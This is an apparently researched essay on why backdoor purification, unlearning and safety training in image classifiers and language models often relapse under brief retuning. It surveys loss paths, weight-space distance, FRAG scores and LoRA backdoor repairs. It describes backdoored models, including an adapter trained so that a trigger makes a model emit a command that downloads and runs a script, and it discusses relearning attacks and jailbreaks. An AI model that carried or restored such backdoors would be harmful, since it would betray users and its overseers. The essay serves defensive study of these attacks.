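In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) varied the data, starting weights and training settings of image classifiers. They found that the shape of the loss along the straight line from the starting weights to the final weights didn't reliably indicate test accuracy. Changing the weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, altered both the shape and the accuracy, but the two weren't correlated. This raises the possibility that the value of $t$ at which a backdoor returns depends partly on training settings that have little to do with relapse. It doesn't contradict Min and colleagues, since Vlaar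 and Frankle didn't study backdoors.

The link between a model's position on the path and relapse is also mostly a correlation across a handful of methods. Exact purification uses the real trigger, which could both make a model hard to retune and move it further along the path, without one effect causing the other. Min and colleagues' method, Path-Aware Minimization, deliberately pushes models along the path and makes them relapse less. This is better evidence of a causal link, although the method also trains on reconstructed triggers.

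A more direct test would be to move an ordinarily purified model further along the same line, past $t = 1$, and then retune it. If robustness depends on position along the path, the new model should resist retuning for longer, provided that it still classifies ordinary images well. The exceptions in the retuning results offer another check. The I-BAU model on ResNet-50 mostly withstood retuning for BadNets, so its backdoor should return unusually late on the path back to the compromised model.

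## Why tuning stops near the starting point

After an ordinary repair, moving the model's weights a short way in a straight line back toward their starting values revives the backdoor. Min and colleagues call this premature convergence, but their measurements don't show why tuning stops so near the starting point. Four explanations are plausible: the training signal may fade, the training examples may miss part of the trigger, tuning may change how a network uses its features without removing them, and defenders may keep the model near its starting point on purpose.

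### The training signal fades

In the earlier one-weight example, the backdoor fired whenever $w$ was above 0. Suppose instead that the chance of the attacker's output on a triggered image rises smoothly with the weight:

$$\sigma(w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}.$$

A defender who trains on triggered images with correct labels lowers the logistic loss $-\log(1-\sigma(w))$, whose gradient is $\sigma(w)$. An attacker who retunes the model lowers $-\log\sigma(w)$, whose gradient is $-(1-\sigma(w))$, which moves $w$ in the opposite direction.

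| Weight $w$ | Purifying gradient | Retuning gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

The purifying gradient equals the probability that the model still gives the attacker's output, so it shrinks towards zero as the test results improve. At $w = -3$, the gradient back towards the backdoor is about 20 times as large as the gradient away from it. With a step size of 0.1, the defender needs about 70 steps to get from 6 to 0, another 220 to reach −3, and another 3,900 to reach −6. The attacker needs about 40 steps to get from −3 back to 0.

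In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier that contained the Blended backdoor. They used clean images amounting to 5% of the training set and trained for 100 passes at the original step size. The attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The gradients in the last convolutional layer were very small from the first batch, because the model already classified clean images well and had little error to learn from. They were no larger for the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor than for the rest.

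That analysis covered only one backdoor and one layer. The same kind of fine-tuning cut the attack success rate of a BadNets backdoor from 93.8% to 1.7%, so weak gradients on clean images don't always keep fine-tuning from removing a backdoor.

FT-SAM, the method that came out of this work, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss and computes the gradient there. This gave larger gradients on the backdoor-related neurons and brought the same Blended backdoor down to 4.9%. FT-SAM models passed the initial test but still relapsed in Min and colleagues' retuning test. Exact purification also uses a loss that fades, yet its repairs mostly last. Fading gradients are therefore a good explanation for why tuning slows down, but they don't explain well why only some repairs last.

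Safety training for language models can have the same property. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied three methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ measures how much the model's preference for the better answer has grown since safety training began. The gradient with respect to $m$ has size $1-\sigma(m)$, which falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.05 when $m$ reaches 3.

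The signal may fade even sooner because refusals are so alike. In a stylised analysis, *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that when almost every harmful request gets the same stock refusal, the model can remove the error using superficial cues before it learns to recognise what makes a request harmful. This argument is heuristic rather than measured, but it fits with the proof in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) that the gradients initially come mostly from the first few tokens of an answer.

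### The training examples miss the trigger

The defender in the one-weight example had the real trigger. With only clean images, the loss wouldn't depend on $w$ and the gradient would be zero. In a real network, the same weights process both clean and triggered images, so training on clean images can still weaken a backdoor, but only as a side effect.

Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyse this with an approximation in which the gradient of the network's output, $\nabla f$, stays fixed during training. In that approximation, a training step on an image $x'$ changes the output on a triggered image $x$ by

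$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\, \ell'(x')\, \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x'),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\ell'(x')$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on $x'$. If the two gradients are at right angles, the step leaves the backdoor alone, however large the error on $x'$. Zhu and colleagues conclude that purification should push directly against the backdoor's direction in weight space while staying at right angles to that of the ordinary task. In practice, this means training on images that the compromised model assigns to the attacker's class and a clean model would classify correctly. A defender has no clean model to check this with.

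Clean-image tuning works worst when the attacker has poisoned only a small share of the training set. Min, Qin and colleagues tested it on four backdoors in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023). It worked when the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the training set, but at 1% it left BadNets with an attack success rate of 99.8%. They suggest an explanation based on the network's features, its internal representation of an image just before the final layer. For the Blended backdoor, the features of triggered images formed a separate cluster at 10% poisoning but mixed with those of ordinary target-class images at 1%. When the features mix, training on ordinary images of that class may help preserve the features the backdoor uses.

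BTI-DBF purifies a model using a reconstructed trigger, while exact purification uses the real one. After retuning, the BTI-DBF models became vulnerable to the backdoor again, but the exactly purified models stayed robust. Average attack success differed by about 90 percentage points, whether the attacker had poisoned 5% or 10% of the training set. Both methods train on images with a trigger and the correct label, so Min and colleagues attribute the difference to the trigger. They argue that current reconstructions don't recover all of the backdoor's features.

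This is the best evidence that imprecise supervision matters, but the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Exact purification ran for 20 passes, while BTI-DBF ran until its loss converged, and the two methods may have trained on different shares of triggered images. An imperfect trigger also doesn't make relapse inevitable, since Path-Aware Minimization uses BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers and averaged only 4.6% after retuning at 5% poisoning. The real trigger doesn't guarantee a lasting repair either. Zhu and colleagues' idealised purification relapsed on Refool, a backdoor whose features overlap heavily with those of the ordinary task. A cleaner experiment would degrade the real trigger by known amounts, hold everything else fixed, and measure how quickly robustness falls.

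### Features survive while their use changes

Tuning could also suppress a behaviour without removing the features behind it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues tested this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), using tasks simple enough that they knew what each network had learned. In some experiments, they compiled a counting program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In others, they trained a small transformer on strings from an artificial grammar.

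In the main task, Jain and colleagues first trained the network to count the letter *a* in a string, among other things, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* appeared exactly once more than *a*, so the network could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one. They call this kind of small addition to an existing capability a wrapper. If the original capability computes $C(x)$, the fine-tuned network computes $g(C(x))$, where $g$ is the wrapper.

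They looked for wrappers in several ways:

- **Pruning.** After fine-tuning at a small step size, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons improved the network's accuracy at counting *a* and reduced its accuracy at counting *b*.
- **Probes.** A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity. Probes could still read the number of *a*s from the fine-tuned network, although a larger step size made this harder in some cases.
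- **Reverse fine-tuning.** They trained the network to count *a* again and compared it with a control that had only ever learned to count *b*.

The reverse fine-tuning results only partly fit the idea of a thin wrapper. Networks whose original training had often included counting *b* regained the old task within 100 to 1,000 updates. Those whose training had rarely included it, the ones where pruning revealed a wrapper, had a modest head start over the control. They took about 3,000 updates, while the control took about 4,500 and needed a larger step size.

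Jain and colleagues then in effect tested retuning on small language models. They trained the models to write children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. One of these models and a control that had never learned to write twists both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 updates, the fine-tuned model included twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 updates, the figures were 69% and 44%. Almost all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories, in which case the gap at 30 updates is four stories. The training loss is firmer evidence, since the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 updates to a level that the controls never reached.

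The 2024 study by Jain and colleagues looked for something similar in safety training. They built artificial instructions that combine an operation with an object, because neither is unsafe alone: "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". After training small models to refuse the unsafe combinations, they examined the change in the weights,

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}.$$

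The weight change $\Delta W$ acted mainly on unsafe inputs, pushing the model's internal activity in directions that the original weight matrix hardly used. It had almost no effect on safe inputs. Jailbreak prompts that succeeded in getting around refusals produced activity similar to that of safe inputs, so $\Delta W$ barely affected them either. This fits the view that tuning makes a small, specialised addition and leaves the original abilities in place.

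Jain and colleagues also tried weights of the form $W_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\Delta W$, where $\alpha = 1$ gives the safety-trained model. With $\alpha$ above 1, the model trained with the least effective of the three methods became more resistant to jailbreaks and still performed well on safe inputs. This resembles the proposed test of moving a purified image classifier past $t = 1$, except that they measured resistance to jailbreaks, not to further fine-tuning. They found similar patterns when they compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, Meta's open-weight language models. However, the chat versions were also trained to follow instructions, so not all of the difference comes from safety training.

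Later work mostly agrees that fine-tuning reuses a model's existing mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) summarises evidence that fine-tuning mainly makes shallow edits to existing representations and circuits. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that fine-tuning a language model on a grammatical task strengthened or duplicated existing mechanisms without adding new ones. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) found that the internal channels most associated with a given ability overlapped far more than chance would predict across different fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Neither experiment involved suppressing a behaviour, so they support the wrapper account only indirectly.

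*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that unlearning reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, from 64.8% to 38.9% on questions about hazardous biology. Training a low-rank adapter on 100 examples brought accuracy back to 61.0% within 25 steps. This fast recovery suggests that much of the knowledge had survived unlearning, although the same training on a model that had never learned the material would be a useful control.

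*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) adds a more serious qualification. It edited language models' weights to strengthen or weaken a behaviour, fine-tuned the models, and checked whether training had reversed the edit. In one condition, where the edit suppressed refusals, fine-tuning restored 69% of the lost behaviour but reversed only about 1% of the edit. No run in any condition reversed more than 2%. Fine-tuning changed the weights more along the edited direction than along random ones, but the change was almost at right angles to the one that would have undone the edit. A behaviour can therefore return while the edit that suppressed it stays in place, presumably because training gives the network another way to use features that are still there.

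It is less clear how much surviving features contribute to relapse in image classifiers. Zhu, Liang and Wu measured high backdoor existence coefficients, which suggests that many features survive purification, but BTI-DBF models relapsed even with low coefficients.

### Defenders choose to stay close

Many settings of a network's weights would fit the defender's few clean images and still do badly on new ones. The compromised weights contain what the network learned from the full training set, so staying near them is an easy way to keep its accuracy.

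Researchers tune and compare purification methods by clean accuracy and attack success. In 2023, Min and colleagues focused on results with clean accuracy of around 92%, and they rejected larger step sizes for ordinary fine-tuning because accuracy fell too far. In 2024, they trained compromised CIFAR-10 models at an initial step size of 0.1 but ran FST and FT-SAM at 0.01. For ANP, they tried a range of pruning thresholds and reported the best combination of low attack success and high accuracy. A superficial repair already does well on both measures, so researchers who choose settings this way have no reason to move the model further from its starting point.

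The 2023 study also gives an idea of the tradeoff. The table shows percentages averaged over four backdoors, with 1% or 0.5% of the training set poisoned.

| Part of the network tuned on clean images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 89.9 |
| Final layer only | 94.4 | 90.9 |
| Whole network | 92.6 | 74.4 |
| Whole network, after resetting the final layer | 93.6 | 52.6 |
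| Everything except the final layer, which is reset and frozen | 91.8 | 15.1 |

Freezing a randomly reset final layer forces the rest of the network to change its features, which removes most of the backdoor but lowers accuracy by almost three points. This trade-off isn't strict, because resetting the final layer and then tuning the whole network gave both higher accuracy and a lower attack success rate than ordinary fine-tuning.

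Some methods explicitly penalise moving away from the starting weights. A common penalty is

$$(\theta - \theta_{\text{compromised}})^{\top} F\, (\theta - \theta_{\text{compromised}}),$$

where $F$ gives more weight to parameters that matter for clean images. Zhu and colleagues (2026) added this to adversarial training, along with another term to protect accuracy, and tested the result on four backdoors. Average clean accuracy rose from 85.1% to 87.1%, but the attack success rate after retuning also rose, from 65.7% to 74.6%. When they instead added terms that target the backdoor's direction and reward moving away from the compromised weights, accuracy fell to 80.8% and attack success after retuning to 6.8%. This is fairly direct evidence that protecting accuracy can make relapse worse, although each variant changed two things at once and most of the increase in the first came from two of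 the four backdoors.

Small steps and short training can't fully explain why tuning stops near the starting point. Zhu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the Blended classifier for 100 passes at its original step size, and it still barely moved because the gradients were so small.

Thorough removal also need not reduce accuracy much. In Min and colleagues' main setting, clean accuracy was 93.5% after exact purification, compared with 94.6% for the compromised models, 92.6% after BTI-DBF, and 93.1% after both I-BAU and FT-SAM. The backdoor returned with all three of those other methods. A defender who has the real trigger can change the backdoor without disturbing much else, but one who lacks it has to make broader changes, and the loss of accuracy depends on how much the backdoor shares with the ordinary task. When Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked their own method with backdoors designed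 to make triggered images resemble the target class internally, the repair still withstood retuning, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%.

Possible damage is harder to see in language models because there are so many abilities to check. In *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), 13 of 14 combinations of model and fine-tuning task caused a collapse on at least one benchmark. Training one model on medical material, for example, improved its medical answers but drastically reduced its accuracy in mathematics. The usual fine-tuning loss has no term for unrelated abilities, so developers often use distance from the original model as a proxy for damage they haven't measured. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) offers some support for this, citing evidence that a model forgets more of its earlier abilities the further its outputs on the new task diverge from the base model's. But in its own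 experiments, one model diverged a long way and the skill it had learned did not become fragile.

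## Whether distance in weight space predicts robustness

If repairs wear off because they leave a model near its starting weights, moving the weights further might make the repairs last. Siddiqui and colleagues found evidence for this in image classifiers, where the unlearning methods that moved the weights furthest were usually the most robust. Later work on language models suggests that distance alone is a poor predictor of robustness.

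### Unlearned classifiers that moved further

Siddiqui and colleagues tried to make a ResNet-18 forget 500 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. In one version all 500 were aeroplanes, and in another they came from every class. They picked unusual images because a network that has never seen a particular ordinary aeroplane will usually classify it correctly anyway, which makes accuracy on ordinary images a poor measure of forgetting. A network retrained without the 500 unusual aeroplanes got slightly under half of them right, and this was the target for the unlearning methods.

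Several methods produced networks that came close to the target but, unlike the retrained network, regained almost all their lost accuracy on the forgotten images after fine-tuning on the remaining training images. They regained less when Siddiqui and colleagues instead fine-tuned them on test images not used in training.

They then measured the straight-line distance between the weights of each unlearned network and the original, and checked whether accuracy dropped along that line. SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and random relabelling, which act on the network's outputs or internal activity rather than directly on its weights, had hardly moved from the original and relapsed badly. Two methods that penalise large weights moved further and relapsed less. Accuracy also dropped along the line between these networks and the original, as it did for the retrained control but not for SCRUB.

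Siddiqui and colleagues built three methods on these observations. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the images to be kept. With their noise level of 0.02 and about 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the network about $0.02\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000} \approx 66$ units. Weight Dist Reg fine-tunes on the same images while rewarding distance from the original weights. The third method adapts Lubana and colleagues' connectivity-based fine-tuning.

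The first two resisted relearning much better than the existing methods. The third, which had a high barrier but a short distance, did worse on CIFAR-10, so Siddiqui and colleagues judged distance the more reliable predictor.

The comparison covers only 13 methods, so the ranking by itself is modest evidence. Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg are better evidence because they are designed to increase the distance, but they change other things too. Weight Distortion, for example, adds random noise, which damages what the network has learned about every image, and the fine-tuning that follows repairs the damage only for the images it includes. The forgotten images may stay forgotten because of this damage, and the large distance may be just a by-product.

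Damage would also help explain why the methods that resisted relearning best had the lowest accuracy on new images. The ranking had exceptions. Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable on the larger ResNet-34, where Siddiqui and colleagues reused their ResNet-18 settings without retuning them, and the connectivity-based method did well on CIFAR-100.

There is some similar evidence from language models. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes REPO, a method that moved the weights substantially further than DPO or NPO and resisted relearning better. But REPO also trains directly against the internal representations in the model's last block, which could explain both results.

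### The same behaviour at different distances

A network's distance from its starting point can change a lot without any change in what it computes. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn,

$$f(x) = a\,b\,x,$$

and suppose that the product $ab$ measures the strength of a backdoor. The compromised network has $a = 2$ and $b = 2$, so the product is 4. A defender wants to bring it down to 1, and many pairs of weights would do.

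| Purified weights $(a, b)$ | Product | Distance from $(2, 2)$ | $a^2 + b^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 4.25 |
| (20, 0.05) | 1 | 18.1 | 400 |

All three networks give identical outputs, but the last is about 12 times as far from the compromised one as the second is. It is also the easiest to retune. If $\ell'$ is the derivative of the attacker's loss with respect to the product, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $a$ by $-\eta\ell' b$ and $b$ by $-\eta\ell' a$. To first order, the product changes by

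$$-\eta\,\ell'\,(a^2 + b^2).$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\ell' = -1$, the first step raises the product by 0.02 in the first network, by 0.04 in the second and by 4 in the third. The most distant network therefore relapses in one step, while the closest changes most slowly.

The weights can move far without repairing the backdoor. For example, $(20, 0.2)$ is 18.1 units from $(2, 2)$, but the product of the weights is still 4, so the backdoor is fully intact.

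The same thing is possible in large networks. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) considered networks built from rectifiers, which pass positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number doesn't affect the output, but it changes the gradients and the curvature of the loss. Because this rescaling can make the same network look flat or sharp, they used it to criticise the theory that networks in flat regions of the loss work better on new data. The same criticism applies to distance in weight space, which rescaling also changes. Rosati and colleagues' rescaled language model gave the same answers as before but needed more updates to relapse, which shows that rescaling can affect retuning.

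Some of the distance in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments may be harmless in this way. Normalisation layers in ResNets largely cancel a uniform rescaling of the weights just before them. A penalty on large weights shrinks those weights, so it can increase the distance from the original network without changing the output much.

Distance may still correlate with robustness among models tuned in similar ways, because ordinary fine-tuning rarely rescales weights as drastically as in the example. But no fixed distance guarantees that safety tuning will last.

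### Which weights moved

Chen and colleagues argue that a lasting repair changes the weights that matter for the forgotten material and leaves alone those that matter for everything else. Their reason comes from how gradients work in a single layer. If the layer's $i$-th output is $\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = g_i\,x_j,$$

where $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output and $x_j$ is the activity arriving through input $j$. Suppose input $j$ is active when the model reads forgotten text and silent when it reads ordinary text. Fine-tuning on ordinary text then gives a zero gradient for every weight attached to that input. A defender who has set those weights to zero will find them still at zero afterwards.

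The Forget–Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG) measures how far a repair follows this pattern, without any retuning. Let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the average size of the activity at input $j$ on forgotten and on retained text. Chen and colleagues score each weight's importance to the forgotten text, and its importance to the retained text, as

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon},$$

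where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They compare both scores with the squared change in each weight, $D_{ij} = (\Delta W_{ij})^2$:

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D).$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common, so a high FRAG score means the repair changed the model most where the forgotten text matters and the retained text doesn't.

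Chen and colleagues tested this on two small Llama models (about one and three billion weights) that had learned and then unlearned facts about invented people. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on a mix of forgotten and retained text and measured how much more of the forgotten text it could reproduce. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and this relapse. A good predictor should have a correlation close to −1, since higher scores should go with less relapse.

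| Models compared | Distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| 24, leaving out Chen and colleagues' own method | −0.10 | −0.74 |
| The 15 smaller models | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| The 15 larger models | −0.17 | −0.72 |

The second row excludes the method designed around the same idea as FRAG, in case that method explains why FRAG does well. FRAG's result barely changes without it, while distance loses almost all its predictive value.

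However, the FRAG figures don't match the scores for individual models in the paper's appendix. Recalculating the second row from those scores gives −0.10 for distance, as reported, but only about −0.3 for FRAG. The appendix rounds many scores to the same value, but no way of breaking the ties gives a correlation stronger than −0.4. One appendix table omits the division by retained activity from its description of the importance score, so the reported correlations may come from a different version of FRAG.

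FRAG should explain why the smaller model relapsed three times as much after RMU as after NPO, though both methods moved its weights about the same distance, but it gives RMU the slightly higher score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score separates pruning from ordinary fine-tuning much better than it ranks methods that change every weight a little.

Direct comparisons therefore give better support to their case that location matters. They built a pruning method, Forget–Retain Pruning (FRP), that zeroes fairly large weights with a high $F$ and a low $R$. They compared it with Selective Pruning, an earlier method that removes whole neurons. In one test, both methods moved the smaller model by about 120 units. The extraction score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.049 after FRP and by 0.144 after Selective Pruning. But FRP had damaged the model more, leaving it with a usefulness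 score of 0.37, compared with 0.50 for Selective Pruning.

A gentler version of FRP can be compared with Selective Pruning at nearly equal usefulness, which averaged 0.49 for both across three amounts of forgotten text. FRP moved the model 81 units and Selective Pruning moved it 121, but their scores rose by similar amounts, 0.102 and 0.113. Moving the model 40 units further added no robustness, and choosing the weights better helped only slightly.

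Chen and colleagues also added random noise to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model until it had moved 404 units, nearly as far as FRP had moved it. Accuracy on questions about cyberattacks fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so the noise had removed very little. This is a good reason not to measure removal by distance, but it is less of an objection to Siddiqui and colleagues, who compared networks that had already lost most of the forgotten images.

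Loss barriers along the straight line between the original and unlearned weights were even less informative. For the smaller Llama, none of the 42 models tuned with ordinary unlearning methods or pruned with FRP had such a barrier, though they differed widely in how fast they relapsed.

The argument about silent inputs is weaker against an attacker who has some of the forgotten text. That text activates the inputs that ordinary text leaves silent, so the attacker can train the weights attached to them. With RMU on the larger Llama, for example, the extraction score rose by 0.07 after fine-tuning on retained text alone and by 0.70 after fine-tuning on both retained and forgotten text.

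FRP slows relapse but does not prevent it. After one pass over the mixed text, the smaller model's extraction score was 0.12 with FRP, 0.14 with NPO and 0.46 with RMU. After ten passes the scores were 0.75, 0.82 and nearly 1, compared with 0.37 for a model that had never seen the forgotten text. FRP also lowered the Qwen model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU and Selective Pruning left it above 76%.

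*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different kind of selectivity. It modified two existing unlearning methods by adding a term that targets the minor components of a model's internal activity, the directions along which that activity varies least. This reduced relearning on all three datasets tested.

### Fixing the size and changing the direction

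Low-rank adapters let researchers separate the size of a weight change from its direction more cleanly. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, put backdoors into adapters for several language models and worked mostly with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights. They trained a rank-8 adapter on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 that ended in a trigger, a short code comment. The model learned to answer the trigger with a command that downloads and runs a script. The attack always worked with the exact trigger, and it worked 60.4% of the time on average across 20 endings, most of them variants of the trigger.

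Their basic repair takes under five seconds. In the adapter's product $BA$, $A$ reads the input and $B$ writes to the output. Fu and Gao recorded how the adapter's output changed when they added an ending to a prompt, and found the direction $u$ along which it varied most. They then removed that direction from $B$:

$$B' = (I - uu^{\top})B.$$

The attack success rate fell to 0%, including on 1,000 new triggered prompts. It even fell to 0% when the endings used to find $u$ were polite phrases such as "thank you", so the defender didn't need to know the trigger.

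Fu and Gao retuned the model by merging the repaired adapter into the base model, attaching a new adapter and training it on five poisoned examples. The table shows attack success rates in percent on 12 test prompts after one and two passes over those examples, and the average training loss during the first pass.

| Starting point | After one pass | After two | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no earlier adapter | 0 | 100 | 2.27 |
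| One direction removed from $B$ | 100 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Six directions removed from $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 100 | 1.98 |
| Benign adapter | 0 | 41.7 | 3.02 |
| Benign adapter, randomly rotated | 0 | 100 | 2.31 |
| Six directions removed, benign ones added | 0 | 25 | 2.65 |

After one pass, the backdoor had fully returned in the model with the basic repair, while the base model still showed no sign of it. Attack success rates were then 92% to 100% for seven other ways of editing the adapter, including versions of ANP and fine-pruning. After the second pass, the base model had learned the backdoor too.

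#### The route that one-sided edits leave open

Fu and Gao prove that removing $u$ from $B$ alone leaves a gradient that can put it back. If $z$ is the input to the adapter, $g$ the derivative of the attacker's loss with respect to the output, and $\beta$ the adapter's fixed scaling factor, then the part of the gradient of $B'$ along $u$ is

$$u^{\top}\nabla_{B'}L = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u^{\top}g)\,(Az)^{\top}\big].$$

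The repair doesn't change $A$, so $Az$ still responds to the trigger. As long as this response correlates with $u^{\top}g$, the gradient isn't zero, and the first training step restores some of what the defender removed.

The two-weight network shows why. If a defender sets $b = 0$ and leaves $a = 2$, the product is zero, but the gradient for $b$ is $2\ell'$. If both weights are zero, both gradients are also zero.

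Most directions would have a nonzero gradient, so having one is a weak condition. In the repaired Qwen adapter, however, the removed direction received on average 3.5% of the gradient's squared size, about 31 times what a random direction would get.

But the theorem doesn't directly explain the relapse in the table. It concerns further training of the same adapter, whereas the main test merged the adapter first, so $A$ no longer existed separately. Fu and Gao checked this by setting $B$ to zero, leaving $A$ intact and then merging. The result behaved like the base model, so the head start in the merged test must come from what is left in the product $BA$. The basic repair had left the adapter's response to the trigger at 58% of its original size.

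They tested this by removing more directions, one at a time, from both $A$ and $B$. After six rounds, the remaining response had fallen from 58% to 12%, and attack success after one pass had fallen from 100% to 0%. Removing more directions also moves the adapter further from its compromised weights, so these results fit a distance explanation equally well.

#### The rotation control

The more informative comparison starts from a benign adapter that Fu and Gao trained on 1,000 clean examples. Its size was 10.09, more than twice the poisoned adapter's 4.38, and it slowed the attacker. After two passes, the attack worked on only five of the 12 prompts, and on 42% of prompts in a larger test with 50 prompts and three random seeds.

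The adapter's size alone does not explain this resistance. Fu and Gao multiplied each $B$ matrix by a random rotation, which keeps the adapter's size and its singular values (how strongly it stretches inputs along its main directions) but sends its output in random directions. The resistance disappeared. Attack success after two passes rose to 100%, and the first-pass loss fell almost to the base model's level.

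Fu and Gao's result with the rotated version is strong evidence that size doesn't explain the benign adapter's resistance, although they tested it on only 12 prompts with one seed. Their control fixes the distance from the base model, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance from a compromised model.

Two further controls come closer to that. Adding random noise to the poisoned adapter until it matched the benign one in size preserved the backdoor's head start, with a first-pass loss of about 0.06. Rotating the poisoned adapter at its original size removed the head start. If the noise is independent of the adapter, it moves the weights about $\sqrt{10.09^2 - 4.38^2} \approx 9.1$ units. A rotation can't move them more than twice the adapter's size, or 8.8 units. The rotation therefore removed the head start even though it moved the weights less than the noise did.

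#### The repair and its limits

Fu and Gao's own repair removes six of the adapter's eight directions from both $A$ and $B$ in a single step. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the repaired model relearns the backdoor no faster than the base model, as measured by attack success, which is about the most that removal can achieve when judged against a clean control.

A second version fills the six empty directions with directions from a benign adapter. Attack success after two passes fell to 25% on the 12 prompts and 43% in the larger test. This version not only removes the backdoor but also makes it harder to learn than it would be for the base model. But it only delays the backdoor, and a third pass brought attack success to 100%.

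The defender also needs a suitable benign adapter. With one trained on only 100 examples, attack success after two passes was 81% in the larger test. Most of the repaired adapter comes from the benign one. The repaired adapter has a size of 9.9, while what remains of the original suspicious adapter has a size of 1.3. A defender who already has a good benign adapter might do just as well to use it and discard the suspicious one.

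The results vary across models and triggers. On InternLM2.5-1.8B, the backdoor fully returned after one pass of retuning, even with six directions removed from both sides. On Spark-X2.6-4B, the basic repair failed before any retuning because the backdoor was spread across all eight directions. When the trigger was a style of sentence or a combination of two phrases, the repair with benign directions added lasted through one pass of retuning but not two.

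The basic repair doesn't distinguish between a backdoor and a useful skill either. When applied to a harmless adapter trained to make the model's replies short, it raised their average length from 56 characters to 119, most of the way back to the base model's 141.

### Which sense of "far" survives

Distance in weight space can still help compare repairs of the same model made with similar methods. A repair that hardly moves the weights at their usual scale gives reason for suspicion, as SCRUB and Circuit Breakers did. A large distance is much weaker evidence of safety, because noise and rescaling can produce it without removing anything.

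A better sense of "far" depends on the training that comes next: how many steps it takes to restore the behaviour, compared with a clean model. For small steps of plain gradient descent, the harmful loss $L_{\text{harm}}$ falls at each step by about

$$\eta\,\lVert \nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) \rVert^2.$$

In the two-weight network, this measure correctly identifies the most distant version as the quickest to relapse. It can also mislead, because it describes only the next step. If both weights are nearly zero, the first steps do very little, but each one makes the next more effective. Calculating the measure also requires harmful examples, and a defender who has those can run the retuning test directly.

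Rescaling affects only some of Min and colleagues' measurements along the straight path between the compromised and purified models. Rescaling both models in the same way changes the distance between them but not the point on the path where the backdoor returns. Rescaling only the purified model can change both the distance and that point, so the position on the path is meaningful only if the two models use the same scale.

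## What safety training changes in a language model

Purification aims to remove something an attacker put into a model. Safety training deals with an ability the model gained in pretraining, when it learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text and became able to write harmful text, among other things. Developers then train the model to decline harmful requests. They mostly don't try to make it unable to fulfil them, so removing the ability may never have been the aim.

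Safety training partly resembles backdoor purification, with the pretrained model corresponding to the compromised model. In both cases, tuning stops a behaviour from appearing in tests, and brief further training can bring it back. The experiments on wrappers also suggest that tuning often leaves a language model's earlier abilities in place.

However, a backdoor is a narrow rule that a model can lose with little effect on its other abilities. Exact purification lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. The ability to write harmful text is much harder to separate from useful abilities. A model that can explain which medicines are dangerous together already has much of what it needs to explain how to poison someone. There is also no obvious clean model to use as a control, because a model that had never learned anything harmful would need different pretraining data, so most studies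 compare the safety-trained model with the pretrained one.

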